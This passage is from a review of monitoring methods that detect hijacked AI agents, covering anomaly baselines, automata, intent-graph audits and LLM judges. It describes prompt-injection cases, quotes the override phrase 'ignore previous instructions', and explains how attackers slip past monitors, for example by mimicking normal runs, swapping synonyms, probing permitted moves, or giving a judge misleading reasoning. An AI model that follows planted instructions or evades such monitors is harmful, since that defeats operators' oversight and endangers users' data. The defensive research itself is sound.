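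A bigger limitation for monitoring is that every run in both tests had already failed, so an operator can't use the results to estimate how often OAT would flag a normal run in a new deployment. Naagarajan and Streif tested whether a much simpler detector can separate failed runs from successful ones. It stores the mean and standard deviation of the hidden states in successful runs as a reference, and scores a new run by the step furthest from that reference. On airline and retail customer-service tasks it reached an AUROC of 0.787, and it ranked runs nearly as well across the two domains as within them. They still recommend calibrating separately for each deployment, because the stored reference doesn't transfer cleanly between domains or agents.

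### Comparing a run with its own task

*Trajectory Guard* takes another approach to a shared baseline by judging each run against its own task instead of the average run. For example, if an accountant asks for their first tax export in eleven months, the run is unusual for the office but matches the request.

The paper describes three designs, each trained only on good runs. The first averaged a run's steps and ignored the task, and its F1 stayed below 0.70. The second trained a text-embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to place each task near its own run and far from the runs of other tasks. F1 rose to about 0.82. This version still ignored the order of the steps, and what it learned from one log format hurt its performance on another (negative transfer).

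The final design takes account of order. One network processes the steps in sequence and compresses the run into a vector, and another compresses the task into a vector of the same size. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

For a task whose own run is at distance d⁺ and another task's run is at distance d⁻, the contrastive loss is

max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 1)

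If the right run is at a distance of 0.5 and the wrong run at 1.2, the contrastive loss is 0.3, and training adjusts the networks until the wrong run is at least 1 further away than the right one. The reconstruction loss penalises errors in rebuilding the sequence of steps, so the network also learns which step orders are usual. On a balanced validation set, the contrastive loss alone gave an F1 of 0.82, the reconstruction loss alone gave 0.75, and the two together gave 0.92.

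This training method probably works better on pooled data than on one deployment's logs. It uses good runs from other tasks as its "wrong" examples, so it needs a variety of tasks. If every customer of an airline asks to change a booking, one customer's run would often suit another's request, and the network would learn little from treating it as wrong.

*Trajectory Guard* pooled two collections of agent runs. Galileo, which covers banking, telecoms and other businesses, records steps as plain-language commands, while AgentAlign records them as structured tool calls. The final model's F1 was 0.88 on Galileo and 0.94 on AgentAlign. This supports using one model for several formats, but because the test runs came from the same two collections, it is little evidence of how well the model would work in a new deployment.

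GPT-5 made the bad runs in this test by taking good runs and inserting one to three steps that didn't belong, such as a search for new apps in the middle of a request about phone contracts. The bad runs are therefore longer than the originals, and the paper's comparison doesn't include a rule based on length alone. Naagarajan and Streif found that length by itself gave an AUROC of 0.64 on their customer-service tasks, so some of *Trajectory Guard*'s success may come from the number of steps.

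The model also caught 86% of 3,802 bad runs from the security benchmark RAS-Eval and 92% of the failed runs in Who&When, without training on either. But these test sets contained no normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Two of the prompted language models did score 100% on Who&When.

### Many kinds of normal in one model

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for reuse, which is that a detector trained on one deployment can serve quite different agent systems without retraining, provided that a small adapter converts each system's logs into a common format.

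The format is a graph. Each node is a step, labelled with the agent's role, the type of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. Arrows between nodes show the order of steps, the flow of data, and delegation and messages between agents. Zhang and colleagues expect that in any good run, agents stick to their roles, information comes from the expected sources, agents hand back the work delegated to them, and retries and loops end.

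Skynet trains on benign runs and altered copies of them. Some copies have harmless changes, such as two independent steps swapped. Others break one of the four expectations as slightly as possible, for example by making a step take its data from the wrong source. Two neural networks, one for the content of the steps and one for the shape of the graph, learn to place the harmless copies near the original and the broken ones far away. Training uses no real attacks or failures, but the broken copies do reflect the designers' ideas of what can go wrong. In one experiment, removing these copies raised the false-positive rate from 0.71% to 1.07%.

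The two networks turn each run G into a vector z(G). A clustering algorithm then sorts the benign vectors into 150 groups, called modes, with centres c₁ to c₁₅₀. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

S(G) = minₖ ‖z(G) − cₖ‖²

A run therefore has to resemble only one kind of normal work to count as normal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 modes with a single one, the detector caught 65.6% of bad runs, down from 94.8%, at the same false-positive rate. These figures come from a separate set of experiments; in the main results, the full detector caught 89.4%. An operator who wants to share a baseline would be unwise to fit one average to everybody's work.

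The training set held 4,494 benign runs from three simulated environments covering household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. Skynet wrongly flagged 5 of 562 held-out benign runs (0.89%) from the same environments. With the same threshold, it caught all 111 unsafe runs from the benchmark Agent-SafetyBench, all 200 failed runs from AgentErrorBench, and 82.7% of 497 unsafe runs from ATBench.

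The normal and abnormal runs came from different benchmarks, so a detector could get these results without transferring well, just by recognising that a run wasn't from the collection it trained on. AgentErrorBench includes household and shopping tasks, so unfamiliar tasks can't fully explain the results there, but its runs may still differ in which agents produced them or how they were logged. Perfect recall across 17 types of failure, even inefficient planning, makes it more plausible that the detector is recognising where runs came from. The ATBench results are some evidence against this. Skynet caught every malicious tool execution in ATBench but only 74% of the attacks that planted instructions in what the agent read, so its score depends on more than which benchmark a run came from.

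ATBench also contains safe runs, which could help settle the question. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios for *ATBench*, and the finished benchmark has 503 safe runs and 497 unsafe ones. Skynet's evaluation used only the unsafe runs. If Skynet also flags most of the safe ones, then catching 82.7% of the unsafe ones means very little. Safe and unsafe runs are hard to tell apart, even for GPT-5.4, which had the highest F1 of the models tested, at 76.7%. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 40% of the safe runs.

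Even if Skynet passed that test, adding deployments would make it more permissive, because a run counts as normal if it is near any one of the baseline's modes. Zhang and colleagues used 150 modes for three simulated environments, and a baseline for hundreds of real businesses would probably need many more. A hijacked billing assistant might then export the whole customer list without raising an alert, because a marketing team elsewhere does the same every week.

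## The case for a separate baseline in each deployment

The main argument for local baselines is that the same call can be routine for one agent and alarming for another. A baseline fitted only to the billing assistant's own runs would contain no weekly export of the customer list, so the hijacked assistant would stand out. Supporters add that many agents do narrow, repetitive work, so their runs are regular enough to profile tightly.

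*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. If the agent sends an email straight after reading a ticket, it has skipped the summary it normally always writes, possibly because of a planted instruction. At another company, whose agent answers tickets without summarising them, the same two calls would be normal.

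### Profiles of individual computer users

Security researchers tried local baselines on people long before they tried them on agents. In *Computer Intrusion*, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) recorded 15,000 Unix commands from each of about 70 people and tested whether statistical profiles could expose masqueraders, people who use somebody else's account. For privacy, they kept the command names but not the arguments. They built a profile for each of 50 target users from that user's first 5,000 commands. They then divided the later commands into blocks of 100 and inserted blocks from the remaining 20 users at random points. The analysts didn't know where these blocks were, and the training data contained no masqueraders' commands.

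The masqueraders were ordinary users doing their own work, so the methods had to tell one normal user from another. Users did have distinctive habits, as almost half of the different commands in the training data were used by only one person. But those commands made up only 3% of everything typed, while commands shared by more than five users made up over 90%.

One of the six methods, called uniqueness, looks for commands that are new to the user and rare among everyone else:

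score = (1/n) × Σ W_c × (1 − U_c/50) × n_c

Here n is the number of commands in the block, n_c is how often command c occurs in it, and U_c is how many of the 50 users have c in their training data. W_c is 1 if c is new to this user. Otherwise it is negative, and more so the larger this user's share of the command's total use, so familiar habits lower the score. Suppose 30 of the 100 commands in a block are new to the user and each appears in the training data of five of the 50 users, while the other 70 appear in everyone's. The score is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.232. With 20 new commands the score would be 0.18, too low to raise an alarm.

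*Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines* (Maxion and Townsend, 2002) reports that the uniqueness method caught 39.4% of masqueraders' command blocks and wrongly flagged 1.4% of normal ones. The method with the highest hit rate, which modelled which command follows which, caught 69.3% but flagged 6.7% of normal blocks. Maxion and Townsend's own method compared how often the user and the other 49 users issued each command. It caught 56% more than uniqueness at a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, which implies a hit rate of about 61%. It needed no examples of masquerading, but it isn't strictly a one-class method because it learns to separate one user from the others.

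These profiles relied partly on other users' data. Uniqueness uses data from all users to score how unusual a new command is, and the transition-based method pulls each user's command frequencies towards the average for all users. Schonlau and colleagues also tried a separate uniqueness threshold for each user, but this tended to work worse than a single threshold. They suggest that this is because a score means the same thing for every user. For agents, by contrast, Naagarajan and Streif recommend calibrating each deployment separately. Schonlau and colleagues' work therefore supports local profiles, but not excluding other users' data entirely.

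### Rules learned from one clinic

An agent's log contains the arguments that the Unix study had to leave out, so a local profile can cover what the agent does with each tool as well as the order of its calls. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector of this kind that learns only from normal runs. It uses only the names, inputs, outputs and order of the agent's tool calls, and needs no access to its prompts or reasoning.

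Their main example is an agent that reads a patient's description of their symptoms and recommends hospital departments. Tool A1 looks up symptom keywords, tool A2 analyses the description, and each department has its own tool, such as B for orthopaedics and M for psychiatry. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent might call A1, A2, B, M. It could equally well consult psychiatry first and call A1, A2, M, B. A detector that stored whole runs would treat these as different behaviours, and with 18 departments it would have to store 306 ordered pairs.

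TraceAegis first works out which tools have a fixed place in the order and which are interchangeable. It gives each tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool appears in any normal run. For example, if one run calls A1, A2, B, M and another calls A1, A2, M, B, then A1 is on level one, A2 is on level two, and B and M share level three. Whenever a run moves a tool to an earlier level, the algorithm revisits every other run containing that tool and adjusts the levels there too.

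TraceAegis uses the levels to cut runs into smaller execution units. Both runs above yield the same two units, A1–A2–B and A1–A2–M, and the 306 ordered pairs reduce to 18 units. The detector can therefore enforce order where it matters without needing an example of every harmless variation.

A language model then turns the units into rules. Suppose the agent refers a patient with knee pain to orthopaedics in one normal run and a patient with arm pain in another. Each run gives a rule with a precondition (the symptom) and an action (the referral). Since both rules come from the same sequence of tools, TraceAegis merges them into one, under which either symptom justifies the referral.

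TraceAegis first checks the structure of a new run. A run that calls B before A1 fails, because no normal unit has that order. If the structure is familiar, TraceAegis then checks the preconditions. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows a path other patients have taken, but the symptoms don't justify it, so TraceAegis flags it as a semantic violation. The bigram model could not have caught this, because its symbols don't include the patient's symptoms.

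The merged rule mentions only knees and arms, so applying it to an ankle takes some general medical knowledge. That knowledge presumably comes from the language model, and the detector's quality does depend on which model it uses. Liu and colleagues tested the detector on simulated runs from the clinic's agent and a company's purchasing agent, with 150 abnormal runs of each type per agent. The false-positive rates below are calculated from their reported precision, recall and accuracy.

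| Detector | Clinic: caught | Clinic: false-positive rate | Purchasing: caught | Purchasing: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 77.7% | 5.0% | 75.7% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis | 96.3% | 3.3% | 93.3% | 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 77.7% | 2.0% | 49.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with TraceAegis | 97.0% | 7.7% | 93.3% | 6.0% |

The local rules help both models catch many more abnormal runs. The benefit is largest for runs that follow a familiar path for the wrong reasons. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 148 of these 150 runs at the clinic, while the model alone caught 113. But the rules also raise the false-positive rate in three of the four comparisons. With a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis wrongly flagged 36% of the clinic's normal runs.

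Cutting runs into units matters most. Without the levels, the DeepSeek-V3 version flagged about 49% of the clinic's normal runs instead of 3%. The rules the language model wrote from whole runs mixed several departments together and left out some symptoms. Removing the preconditions did less damage, lowering F1 from 0.965 to 0.908.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's vulnerability-detection agent, which works through five stages in a fixed order. Testers hid instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository. When the agent read the file, it wrote its report before verifying the code, and the verification step ran a script that opened an outside connection. No single call contained an obviously malicious string. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 planted anomalies of this general kind, or 94%. That figure doesn't measure how many of the company's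 ordinary runs would raise an alert.

### A map of permitted calls

TraceAegis examines runs and reports violations. Praetor, the system in Dang's paper, is stricter and blocks a call before the tool receives it. It learns an automaton, a map of states and the moves allowed between them, from one agent's normal runs. Each state is the latest tool called and up to three tools before it. Praetor blocks a request if no normal run moved from the current state to the requested tool. It also discards states with fewer than three recorded moves out of them, because so few examples are a poor basis for judging a call's arguments.

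Unlike the smoothed bigram model, Praetor treats every unseen move as forbidden, which is practical only for an agent that behaves very regularly. Dang's customer-service agent has 15 tools, but each state permits an average of only 1.8 of them next. Pooling would weaken this kind of baseline because a map merged across several companies would permit every move that any of their agents makes. The agent that always writes a summary could then skip it without being flagged if another company's agent does so.

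Each permitted move also has guards on its arguments. A number must lie within the range of past values, widened by 5% at each end. If past refunds ran from 10 to 200 dollars, Praetor would accept 9.50 to 210. Arguments with a few fixed options must match a value from the normal runs. For free text, Praetor converts each past value into a vector and averages them into a centre, c. It accepts a new text v if

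d(v, c) ≤ r + 0.05

where d is the cosine distance, which measures how far apart two vectors point, and r is the distance of the most remote past value.

Dang tested Praetor on three structured workflows, covering customer service, database administration and operating-system automation. On average, 2.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 79.0% without a defence and 12.8% with Aegis, a firewall that mostly inspects calls one at a time. None of 3,000 attempts to steal data through several steps succeeded. In a separate test on normal work, Praetor caused 2 of 100 held-out tasks to fail by blocking a call they needed. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%.

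The profile became much less useful when the agent changed. When Dang replaced a random 20% of the agent's tools without updating the automaton, 24% of normal tasks failed. The failure rate fell to 3.8% after he updated it with 350 sequences that a person had approved. He estimates that an analyst would need 8.75 hours to approve them.

The low attack rates are partly due to how the test was built. The normal runs came from one public collection, ToolBench, and the attacks from another, Agent Security Bench. In the customer-service workflow, 42% of the multi-step attacks failed because they ended with a tool that no normal run had used. A list of allowed tools would have stopped those. The automaton contributes more in operating-system work, where the agent has 45 tools and only 15% of the attacks ended with an unknown one. Some of the remaining blocks may also come from differences between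 the collections, a problem that also affects Skynet's results.

Dang also attached data-stealing actions to the beginnings of 1,000 normal runs. Only 14 of the resulting sequences followed permitted moves, and the argument guards stopped all 14. A simulated attacker that could test requests and see which ones Praetor blocked recovered 88% of the permitted moves with 100 tries per state, including moves to the most sensitive tools. Its attacks still succeeded only 1.2% of the time, so the guards provide most of the protection against a persistent attacker.

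The guards on free text can miss a harmful text that resembles a normal one. When Dang had a program swap words for synonyms, 18% of the attack texts got through. He therefore adds exact lists of permitted values for sensitive arguments such as file paths. If an operator lists every sensitive argument, evasion falls to 0.4%. Such lists are reasonable for an agent that always reads the same log directory, but a list of permitted email recipients would block the first message to every new client.

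Attackers can also stay within the profile. An agent whose job includes reading tickets could read a hundred of them in a row and reveal a lot of customer data without taking an unfamiliar action. Dang suggests limiting how often an agent can repeat a loop and adding a separate detector for unusual volumes.

These tests did not compare Praetor or TraceAegis with a shared baseline. Dang compared Praetor with Aegis and a prompt filter, while TraceAegis was compared with language models working alone. The results are good evidence that a local profile can protect a structured workflow, but the claim that it does so better than a shared baseline rests on the argument about what a shared baseline would have to permit.

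### How regular agents' runs are

Both systems depend on agents repeating themselves, and at the level of tool names they often do. Cho and colleagues checked how well new runs fitted their state machines, which are also automata. On a collection of desktop tasks, 99.7% of the steps in the average held-out run fitted, and on several other collections the figure rounds to 100%. On the collections where the researchers tested this, the automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled versions of real runs, so they don't simply accept everything. Unlike Praetor's automaton, though, they also learned from failed runs.

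The regularity appears to come mainly from the deployment. On tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a single automaton fitted the runs of four different language models. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's tools, tasks and prompts affect its sequence of calls more than its language model does. If so, a local baseline might still work after a change of model, though not after a change of tools. But the automaton had learned from all four models' runs, and testing it on a model left out of training would have been a harder test.

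An automaton that fits so well can also be too permissive to stop an attack. With one state per symbol, a 15-tool agent would need about 16 states, whereas Praetor kept 450 for its customer-service agent. Dang varied how many earlier tools each state recorded and tested attacks that begin with three normal calls. All of the attacks succeeded when states recorded one earlier tool, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three, although three is also the number of normal calls that open each attack. Recording five made 7.1% of normal tasks fail, because many legitimate histories became too rare to keep. Cho and colleagues' automata record even less history than the one-tool version, so as a list of permitted moves they would presumably have allowed all of these attacks.

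Bühler and colleagues measured regularity in more detail, using the commands an agent ran, the files it used and the hosts it contacted. For each of these, they calculated the proportion of a run's activity that went to each item, and compared two runs with proportions p and q:

similarity = Σ min(p, q) / Σ max(p, q)

If one run divides its connections equally between two hosts and another connects only to the first host, their similarity is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Runs with identical proportions score 1, and runs with nothing in common score 0. The overall similarity is the average of the scores for commands, files and hosts.

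With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent's model, sets of three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60, while sets that mixed runs of two tasks averaged 0.30. Each mixed set contains one pair of runs from the same task, so pairs from different tasks must have averaged only about 0.15. The researchers made this contrast as large as they could by pairing each task with the one whose documentation was least like its own, so tasks within one real business would probably have more in common.

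### Agents with open-ended work

Those figures also suggest the main objection to local baselines, which is that normal behaviour depends more on the task than on the deployment. A clinic's triage agent does one kind of task, so a baseline for its deployment is nearly the same as a baseline for its task. But a general assistant may do dozens of unrelated tasks for the same employer, and a baseline broad enough to cover them all has many of the weaknesses of one shared across deployments.

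Dang accepts this limit and designed Praetor for agents with a single role. He also tested it on a travel planner with 32 tools, where 8.6% of attacks succeeded, and on a research agent with 64 tools, where 12.6% did. The second rate is about the same as that of Aegis on the structured workflows, and Aegis does not learn which calls may follow which. When work is more varied, the profile permits more sequences of calls, and more attacks fit within them. Dang does not report how often normal tasks failed for these two agents, but the rate is probably higher than 2%, since 500 training runs will miss more of the legitimate sequences when the work is varied. An operator's profile could then allow too many attacks and also block too many normal tasks.

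Strict profiles can fail even on a single task if the agent has to improvise. Bühler and colleagues recorded three runs of a task that involved finding invented references in a bibliography, and all three passed the tests. The first two runs were fairly similar. In the third, the agent used a download command 32 times and contacted three websites that neither of the others had used. A list of permitted commands and hosts based on the first two runs would have blocked much of the third. It is less clear whether the list should have done so, because the researchers' own reviewers marked the web search as activity the task had not called for.

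An operator could keep a separate profile for each kind of task the assistant does. But to choose the right one, the detector would have to identify which task the user had asked for. If it instead accepted any run that fit any profile, an attack could go undetected by matching another task's normal behaviour, as with Skynet's 150 modes.

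## The case for testing actions against the request or against known attacks

A monitor that can work out what the user asked for may not need a profile of past behaviour, because it can compare each action with the request directly. It would not flag the person booking a meeting room, since they asked for a room. It would flag an email to a stranger that nobody had asked for, even in an office that sends email all day. Because it needs no past runs, an operator can use it from the first day of deployment.

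Other critics of learned baselines prefer to look for known attacks, either by training a detector on labelled examples or by writing signatures (attack descriptions that software can match). They think recognising a familiar threat is easier than interpreting an unfamiliar event.

### Turning a request into a plan

Shavit's intent-graph audit asks a language model for a plan once per task, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. The model receives the agent's standing instructions, the user's request and a catalogue of every tool in the deployment. It returns a graph of goals. Each goal v has a set of permitted tools Λ(v), a test Πᵥ that a call's arguments must pass, and sometimes earlier goals that the agent must complete first. Ordinary code then checks every call the agent makes, without consulting the model again. It allows a call e if the plan contains a goal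 v for which

tool(e) ∈ Λ(v), Πᵥ(arguments of e) is true, and the agent has completed every goal that v depends on.

Two further checks, for calls that would unlock administrative steps and for arguments reused from rejected calls, caught few attacks.

The prompt tells the model to list only tools that the request plausibly needs, and to restrict an argument only where the request specifies its value. If a user asks for the minutes to be sent to a particular address, the plan can require that address. But if the minutes should go to everyone who attended, the agent has to look up the addresses, so the plan must leave the recipient open.

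The plan for the networking event request contained only calendar and contact lookups. The attacker's text in the event description could not add send_email to it, because the plan was complete before the agent opened the event. Shavit generated the plan three times, and each version blocked the email and allowed the two legitimate calls. A check typically takes about six microseconds.

### What the plan stops and what it interrupts

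Shavit replayed logged AgentDojo runs on 76 tasks that he had held out when designing the audit. The audit does not learn from past runs, normal or attacked. In the table, attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the attack worked and the audit would not have flagged the first malicious call. The "harmful step" column ignores malicious calls that only look up the user's own data, such as an email search, and uses the first one that changes something or reaches outside.

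| Checks | Attack success, first call | Attack success, harmful step | Normal tasks flagged | Normal tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools only | 10.2% | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Full audit, with order of steps | 3.3% | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, local reads allowed | 13.4% | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

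The list of permitted tools provides most of the protection. Enforcing the order of steps adds little security and nearly doubles the share of normal tasks blocked. Even perfect rules for arguments and ordering would leave some false alarms, because the plans listed about four tools each, and 15% of normal runs needed a tool the plan had left out.

In the full audit, 44% of the false alarms in normal runs were for calls that only read the user's own messages, files or similar data. Letting these calls through didn't change attack success at the harmful step. Web page fetches still had to be audited, because an agent can leak data in the address it requests. When Shavit exempted them too, attack success at that step rose from 2.0% to 5.8% under the full audit.

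The two figures in the last row, 8.8% of normal tasks blocked and 4.3% attack success, rest on different assumptions. The 4.3% applies only if the operator holds back every flagged call, and the audit flags something in a quarter of normal tasks. The 8.8% counts only blocks, the stricter verdict, which in this version applies only to tools outside the plan. An operator who stopped only blocked calls would see attack success of about 9.6%, the same as with the tool list alone.

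Shavit tried to reduce the number of flags by having a reasoning model review flagged calls. The model received the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not what the tools returned. In the version that allows local reads, it cleared 7 of 28 flagged calls from normal runs and none of the 226 flagged harmful ones. The share of normal tasks with a flag fell from 27.6% to 21.1% on the one set of plans he used for this test. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

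A simpler defence comes close to these results. AgentDojo's tool filter has a language model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts, and the agent can use only those. Attack success fell to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of normal tasks, compared with 67.1% without a defence. Those figures come from complete runs, in which an agent can try another approach when a tool is missing. A replay can't capture this, so it probably overstates both how secure the audit is and how much it disrupts normal work.

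The replayed agent is also old. In Shavit's live pilot, a newer agent based on GPT-5.2 read the planted instructions in all 20 attacked runs, but no attack succeeded. The audit had nothing to prevent, so he didn't run it. Newer agents may still fall for better attacks, but nobody has measured how much the audit would help them, and their operators would have to accept the interruptions.

The audit detects hijacks much better than learned profiles do. It caught 76% of malicious calls in the test where Shavit's behavioural detectors caught at most 12% at the same false-positive rate. But it was no better than chance at detecting that another person had taken over the session, because the intruder's requests then define the plan.

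### A language model that judges each action

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, an experimental monitor from Meta that judges actions without first making a plan. After each action, it gives a second language model the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the action to be judged. It leaves out tool outputs, so text planted in a web page can reach the second model only if the agent repeats it.

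The prompt contains worked examples and instructions for the judge to describe the agent's reasoning, infer whether the action serves the request, and give a verdict of true or false. For example, if the user wants a summary of renewable-energy news, searching for articles is acceptable but reading the user's private notes isn't.

In one AgentDojo log, a user asked the agent to look at the websites of two people, Dora and Eve, and send them feedback. The judge accepted the visit to Dora's site. The agent then opened a site the user had never mentioned, and the judge flagged it after about a second and a half.

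AlignmentCheck's prompt instructs the judge to give the agent the benefit of the doubt. The judge should accept any action related to the request, even if it doesn't directly advance it, and any action with no apparent effect, such as waiting. Shavit's audit instead blocks any tool that the planning model didn't foresee. AlignmentCheck should therefore interrupt legitimate work less often, but it is more likely to miss an attack that stays close to the subject of the request.

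AlignmentCheck uses an existing language model and needs no training on agent runs. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, it caught just over 83% of hijacks on Meta's own benchmark of 300 attacked and 300 normal scenarios, and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the normal ones. On logged AgentDojo runs from ten different models, it reduced attack success from 17.6% to 2.9%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%, which implies that it flagged about a tenth of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. This rate may be higher than the 2.5% on Meta's benchmark partly because false flags add up over the steps of a run.

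These results depend on a capable judge. Smaller models also stopped attacks, but some blocked too much normal work to be useful in practice. A large model makes each check slower and more expensive, so Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend full checks mainly for agents that handle sensitive data or critical actions.

The judge also relies on the reasoning the agent writes down. Agents often state their motives, for example that they are transferring money because a website told them to. If an agent gives a misleading reason or none, the judge has only the action to assess. An attacker could also plant text meant to persuade both the agent and the judge.

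### Requests that leave the route open

Checking an agent's actions against the user's request is most useful when the request settles what the agent should do. Some defences require the user to declare permitted actions in advance, but *No More, No Less* (2026) argues that this is infeasible for long command-line tasks, where the steps only emerge as the agent explores. For example, if a user asks an agent to repair a program and an error message shows that a package is missing, the agent should probably install the package, even though the user never mentioned it. But an attacker could also use that error message to plant an instruction to install something harmful.

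A list of permitted tools is also less effective for command-line work. An office assistant has separate tools for reading a calendar and sending an email, so the audit can allow one and block the other. A coding agent may have a single tool that runs any command, so permission to use it covers reading, deleting and uploading files. The audit would then have to rely on the tool's arguments, and 61% of the goals in Shavit's plans left those unrestricted.

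A judge can mistake a planted step for part of the task. In an example from *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a user asks an agent to download a dataset by following a documentation page, which tells readers to open ten terminal windows as part of the download. The agent had already downloaded the dataset, but the guardrail took the instruction for ordinary guidance and approved opening the windows.

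Request-based monitors also raise alarms about agents that nobody has attacked. *AgentTracer* (2026) reports that one such monitor, tested on 100 runs without planted instructions, flagged 38 of the 394 actions it could evaluate. A manual review found that 25 of these departed from the user's intent, which left 13 false flags among 369 legitimate actions, or 3.5%. An operator who wants to know about every kind of misbehaviour would welcome the 25 correct alerts, but one looking only for hijacks would have to filter them out. *AgentTracer* attributes an action to an attack only when it can trace a path from outside content to the action.

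### Learning from attacks that have already happened

Sommer and Paxson (2010) made the best-known argument against anomaly detection as the main defence in *Outside the Closed World*, a paper on network intrusion detection. They argue that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter, for example, learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary messages. An anomaly detector learns only from normal examples, so it has to assume that they cover all normal activity. Network traffic varies too much for that assumption to hold, and an agent's work probably does too.

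Sommer and Paxson also point out that an anomaly has to be interpreted before it becomes a useful report. An alert that a run is unusual leaves the operator to find out whether it matters, while a match with a known attack already suggests what happened. They still see a use for anomaly detection, but recommend giving it a narrow and well-understood job. Dang restricts his profiles to agents with a single role, which fits that advice.

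LlamaFirewall includes PromptGuard 2, a small model trained on labelled examples to recognise known attack techniques in what an agent reads, such as the phrase "ignore previous instructions". By itself, it reduced attack success on the AgentDojo logs from 17.6% to 7.5%, and task completion fell by less than one percentage point. AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks but reduced task completion much more. Using the two together reduced attack success to 1.75%. Chennabasappa and colleagues note that these logs contain only a narrow class of attacks. An earlier version of PromptGuard was designed to detect hijacking more broadly, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted.

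### Whether normal runs give a head start

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested whether training on normal runs first could reduce the number of labels needed afterwards, which would help operators who have few labelled attacks. He represented each run as a graph of tool calls and used two copies of the same neural network. He first trained only one copy on normal runs, teaching it to match two altered versions of each run, with some features hidden and some links removed. He then trained both copies on labelled normal and attacked runs.

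The table gives the AUROC of each approach on two benchmarks as the share of available labels increases.

| Labels used | RAS-Eval, normal runs first | RAS-Eval, labels only | ATBench, normal runs first | ATBench, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.547 | 0.584 | 0.530 | 0.508 |
| 5% | 0.556 | 0.707 | 0.553 | 0.615 |
| 10% | 0.686 | 0.800 | 0.545 | 0.635 |
| 25% | 0.796 | 0.827 | 0.631 | 0.681 |
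| 100% | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.730 | 0.733 |

Starting with normal runs gave no reliable advantage. It mostly lowered scores when labels were scarce, though it helped slightly on ATBench with 1% of the labels, where both versions were close to chance. Scores varied a lot between repetitions at the smallest label shares, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. On a third, combined collection, the two approaches were nearly equal throughout.

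Both versions were trained on labelled attacks before Zavrak tested them, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a one-class detector works. It also tests only one way of learning from normal runs, which is to train the model to recognise when two damaged copies come from the same run. That differs from learning what normal runs have in common, and another method might give a better starting point.

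Even a tenth of the training labels in RAS-Eval includes roughly 300 attacks, because the dataset has 3,797 attacked runs and 605 normal ones. An operator who has seen only three attacks is in a situation closer to the top row of the table, where neither approach works.

Labels also helped little with attacks that resemble normal work. Another of Zavrak's supervised detectors caught 87% of attacks that changed both what the agent sent to a tool and what the tool returned, but only 37% of those that changed just what the agent sent, for example by substituting one file path for another. The test included only 57 such attacks, but the weakness is plausible because an ordinary new task can also involve a different file path. The training data already included these kinds of attack, so the detector may do worse against a new method.

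### Using anomalies to choose what to label

Supervised detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar but harmless behaviour. Gelman and Bergeron, in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, describe this problem in a classifier of computer commands at the security company Sophos. The harmless commands that are easiest to label at scale are common and simple, so a classifier trained on them tends to mistake rare, complicated ones for attacks.

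The researchers therefore used anomaly detection to find training examples rather than to raise alerts. Three unsupervised detectors, including an isolation forest, picked out unusual commands from about 50 million distinct ones a day. The researchers removed near-duplicates and had a language model label the rest as harmless or malicious. Analysts checked a week of these labels and found that the "harmless" labels were almost always correct. The researchers then added the harmless anomalies to the classifier's training data.

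On a test set based on investigations of real incidents, this process raised one classifier's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.89. A second classifier, whose original labels came from simple text-matching rules, improved from 0.71 to 0.77. A scaled-down version of the process, which sampled 4 million commands a day, left the second classifier almost unchanged. The anomaly detectors helped by finding unusual commands that turned out to be harmless, so the gains didn't depend on the detectors finding attacks.

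An operator of AI agents could treat the room booking the same way. The anomaly detector would pass it to a reviewer, who would add it to the examples of normal work instead of sending a security alert. But the labels might be less reliable than they were for commands, because whether an email is harmless can depend on what the user asked for. The reviewer would therefore need to see the request.

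### Attacks that nobody has labelled

Supporters of anomaly detection mainly reply that labels and signatures only cover attacks that someone has already recognised. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. One of them, an AI safety researcher, argued that defining normal behaviour and flagging departures from it is the best available way to find threats nobody has seen before. Bollinger and colleagues concluded from their interviews with him and two cybersecurity specialists that anomaly detection was the most practical approach.

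Another interviewee, an AI security engineer, was much less positive about anomaly detection's record. The engineer described years of attempts to flag abnormal server and browser behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". The engineer said signatures written by people for known threats had worked better.

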